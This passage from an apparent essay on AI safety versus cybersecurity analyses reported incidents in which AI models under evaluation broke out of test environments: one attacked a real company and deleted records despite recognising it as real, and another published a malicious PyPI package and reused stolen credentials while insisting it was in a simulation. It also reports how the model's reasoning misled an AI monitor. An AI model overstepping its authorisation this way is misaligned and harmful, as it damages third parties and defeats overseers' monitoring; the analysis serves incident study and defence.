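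OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found within two days. It discovered a fourth in August. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

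| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
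| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It found a fictional company's instructions telling programmers to install a package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish one under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. One of the systems that installed the package belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's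 database. PyPI's defences removed the package in less than an hour.

Other organisations had similar incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. TechTarget's *AI model incidents highlight security concerns* names Meta among the companies whose models entered outside systems. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) says Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Security firms have also lost control of test agents. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a case in which a misconfigured firewall let an agent start scanning systems outside the network it was supposed to test.

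### Two faults in the same incident

The security fault in Anthropic's incidents was the open connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked it properly, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It thought the models had reasonably treated their instructions as true.

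In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

To test what drove Mythos 5, the researchers restarted it from points in the original record after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

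The other models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the company's name matched that of its fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped by itself, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

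Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't measure how often the models would attack real systems, because a program was trying to provoke them and they always correctly judged part of the setting to be fake.

One training decision probably made the problem worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded the model for giving up on them. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, although it has not found a single cause for the biased reasoning.

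Anthropic is judging its own model here, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. But the case for a safety fault doesn't depend on what Mythos 5 believed, because in the reruns, strong evidence of real victims had little effect on its actions.

### What each discipline would have caught

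A security engineer could have tried to open an outside web page from each test machine before the test began. This check would probably have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated. But the check would not have revealed the behaviour of Mythos 5, which some of Anthropic's partners use without its safeguards against cyberattacks.

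The same check would have helped little in the other two well-documented cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. OpenAI's environment was closed until the models found a way out, so engineers would have had to attack the barrier themselves to find the flaw.

Safety engineers could have caught the behaviour before release, but Anthropic's tests missed it. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. A hazard analysis could have led to such a test, because an analyst using STPA asks what happens when a controller is wrong about its situation, and "there is no internet access" is an obvious statement to doubt. Better training alone wouldn't be enough, though, since the newest models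 still caused harm in about a third of the simulated runs.

Anthropic also checked which of its existing monitors would have detected the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block cyberattacks by users | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Automatic check before each action | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% | Denies 55% |
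| Later review, including the model's reasoning | Flags about 1% and probably misses the incident | Catches it | Catches it |
| Later review of actions without the reasoning | Flags about 50% | Flags nothing | No result given |

The filters would also block legitimate security tests, so Anthropic turns them off for those tests. The most worrying result comes from the later review of Mythos 5. The model's reasoning about a simulation led the monitor, also an AI model, to conclude that no real harm was occurring, so a behavioural flaw had weakened a security control. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor fixes this for Mythos 5, but a monitor without it would have missed the research model, which was detected through its own comments about the harm. It would be sensible to run one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it.

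Anthropic's new rules for testers address both faults. Testers must verify the isolation, monitor each run live and state which targets are allowed. They must write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that might be false. They must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with no permitted way to succeed tends to look for one that isn't permitted.

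### The dispute between the professions

Safety researchers and security specialists drew different lessons from these events. In the TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, Booth (2026) describes a clash over how to control AI and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

Many safety researchers see the incidents as early signs of something much worse. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that developers had long expected such an event and that the best scientists "still don't know how to prevent it". Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten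 years at more than 10%.

Security specialists mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that security fundamentals from the past three decades still decide the outcome. Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, told Axios that the labs' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective eye roll" among practitioners. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that nobody from cybersecurity or incident response was present when researchers briefed US senators on the dangers of AI.

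Security specialists and safety researchers disagree partly because they are addressing different questions. Security specialists have good evidence about how to prevent the kinds of incidents that have already happened. Safety researchers are mainly worried about more capable models, for which the same precautions may not be enough. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. But he would not predict the future, and he thinks alignment is much harder to work on than security.

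Kapoor and Narayanan try to find a middle position. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion and that OpenAI should have used them. But they reject the idea that old techniques are enough to control agents, because agents will keep getting better at escaping. They would spend additional money on control before alignment, make companies liable for what their agents do, and set standards for how companies organise this work. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions on their own.

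The results for Mythos 5 support investing in control, since a barrier works even when a model's reasoning is wrong. They also show a limit of control, because a monitor that relies on a model's explanations works only if those explanations are reasonably honest.

An earlier dispute concerned the name of the UK's institute. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports that Britain and the United States also declined that month to sign an international declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* did not object to the new name but warned against looking only at misuse, which it compared to worrying about an aircraft's pilot and ignoring the safety of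 the aircraft.

The institute still studies malfunctions. Its August 2026 report was about a model that exceeded its permissions even though no user was misusing it. The new name signaled less interest in some harms, particularly bias, but it does not reliably indicate whether the institute studies accidents or attacks.

### STPA-Sec and the two car standards

Engineers have methods for analysing accidents and attacks together. William Young, an Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec in the early 2010s as an extension of STPA. Its users follow the same steps but also look for deliberate causes of each unsafe action.

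For the clinic, the analysis of an unsafe metformin renewal might produce these pairs:

| Part of the process | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney result | The laboratory sends a scanned letter that the agent doesn't read | Someone sends a forged letter reporting healthy kidneys |
| The agent's rules | Nobody set an age limit for results | An intruder changes the limit |
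| The order | A network fault sends it twice | Someone records it and sends it again |
| Referral to a clinician | The clinic is closed for a holiday | False requests fill the queue |

A joint analysis can also reveal harm caused by a safeguard. Under the supplier's safety requirement, a metformin request goes to a clinician whenever the record contains an unread laboratory document newer than the last kidney result. An outsider could send a blank "laboratory letter" for every patient whose name he knows. None of those patients' metformin requests would then go through automatically, and some patients might run out of tablets. A safety team could easily miss this because the rule works as intended, and a security team might miss it because the outsider steals nothing. The clinic could give priority to letters that arrive through an authenticated laboratory connection and have staff check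 the rest each day.

STPA-Sec focuses on control, but a thief can copy patient records without affecting any command. The analysis will overlook such a theft unless someone lists loss of privacy among the losses at the start.

The car industry keeps its safety and security analyses separate but connects them. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, and ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity. Suppose a car automatically unlocks its doors after a crash so rescuers can get in. The safety engineers consider what happens if the doors stay locked. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often people are in that situation and whether anyone could still avoid the harm. The security engineers consider a thief who fakes the crash signal to open a parked car. Because the thief can choose his moment, they rate how feasible the attack is, including the time, skill and equipment he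 would need.

The safety and security analyses overlap in how they rate damage. ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers rate an attack's effects on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy, and its safety ratings follow the severity scale of ISO 26262. So if a thief's false signal could also unlock the doors at motorway speed, the security team would describe the possible injuries in terms the safety team already uses. ISO 26262 also requires companies to maintain communication between the two disciplines. Neither standard specifies which goal should take priority in a conflict, so the car maker still has to decide how strong the evidence of a crash must be before the doors unlock.

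Some evidence suggests that joint analysis finds more problems. In 2015, Georg Macher and colleagues combined the car industry's hazard analysis with STRIDE, the checklist of threats, and applied the result to a car's battery management system. They reported about a third more hazardous situations than with the conventional hazard analysis. The conventional method wasn't looking for attacks, which makes the increase less impressive. A fairer test would compare a joint team with separate safety and security teams that spent the same total hours, but few published studies do this.

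In its first review, Anthropic found the open connection and largely excused the models. When it later studied the models' behaviour, it found a fault that repairing the connection would not have fixed. But Anthropic also had more time for the second study, so the improvement can't all be credited to combining the two disciplines.

### Separate methods, joint planning or security first

Lin and colleagues would keep separate definitions and methods for safety and security and combine the results in risk management. The best argument for this is that the tools can't replace each other, since a checksum doesn't stop an attacker and a secret key doesn't correct a wrong dose. Separate fields also let funders see which kind of work they are paying for and let researchers develop expertise. The danger is that each team passes its own tests and nobody checks how their work interacts, as with the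 blank laboratory letters.

Qi and colleagues want safety and security both considered explicitly throughout, whatever terms people use. They point out that researchers may call for "AI safety" rules and mean security as well, while officials who define safety more narrowly leave security out. The International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that the nuclear safety and nuclear security communities, which have long been separate, would benefit from working together more.

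Considering both also leads to fairer judgements about safeguards. Critics of jailbreak research say that a chatbot's bomb instructions are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if today's answer is useless, because later models will give better ones. They also note that refusal training can reduce accidental harm even when determined attackers get past it, which a single verdict of "works" or "doesn't work" would hide. Their approach has drawbacks: it takes more people and more meetings, and a team responsible for everything may do the less familiar half badly.

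Tallam argues that security has to come first because every other protection depends on it. This is convincing for safety evidence, since a supplier's test results apply only to the model it tested and are of little use if an intruder can replace that model or change its instructions. It is also a good argument for isolating powerful models before studying their behaviour, since the tests themselves can cause harm.

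However, security is not always the most urgent job, even if it is the foundation. More security would not have helped the patient whose kidney result came in a scanned letter, and the clinic could harm many people while it perfected its defences. Tallam, who works for a security company as well as at the University of California, Berkeley, says little about when a system is secure enough to turn to safety.

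A mixture of the first two positions fits the evidence best. The supplier should start with one list of losses and one diagram of the system, use separate specialists and tests for safety and security, and then make one release decision. Whenever either team changes a control, the other should check it, because that check would reveal the blank letters and the forged staff notes. The supplier should also give one named person the authority to settle conflicts, preferably before the login service fails.
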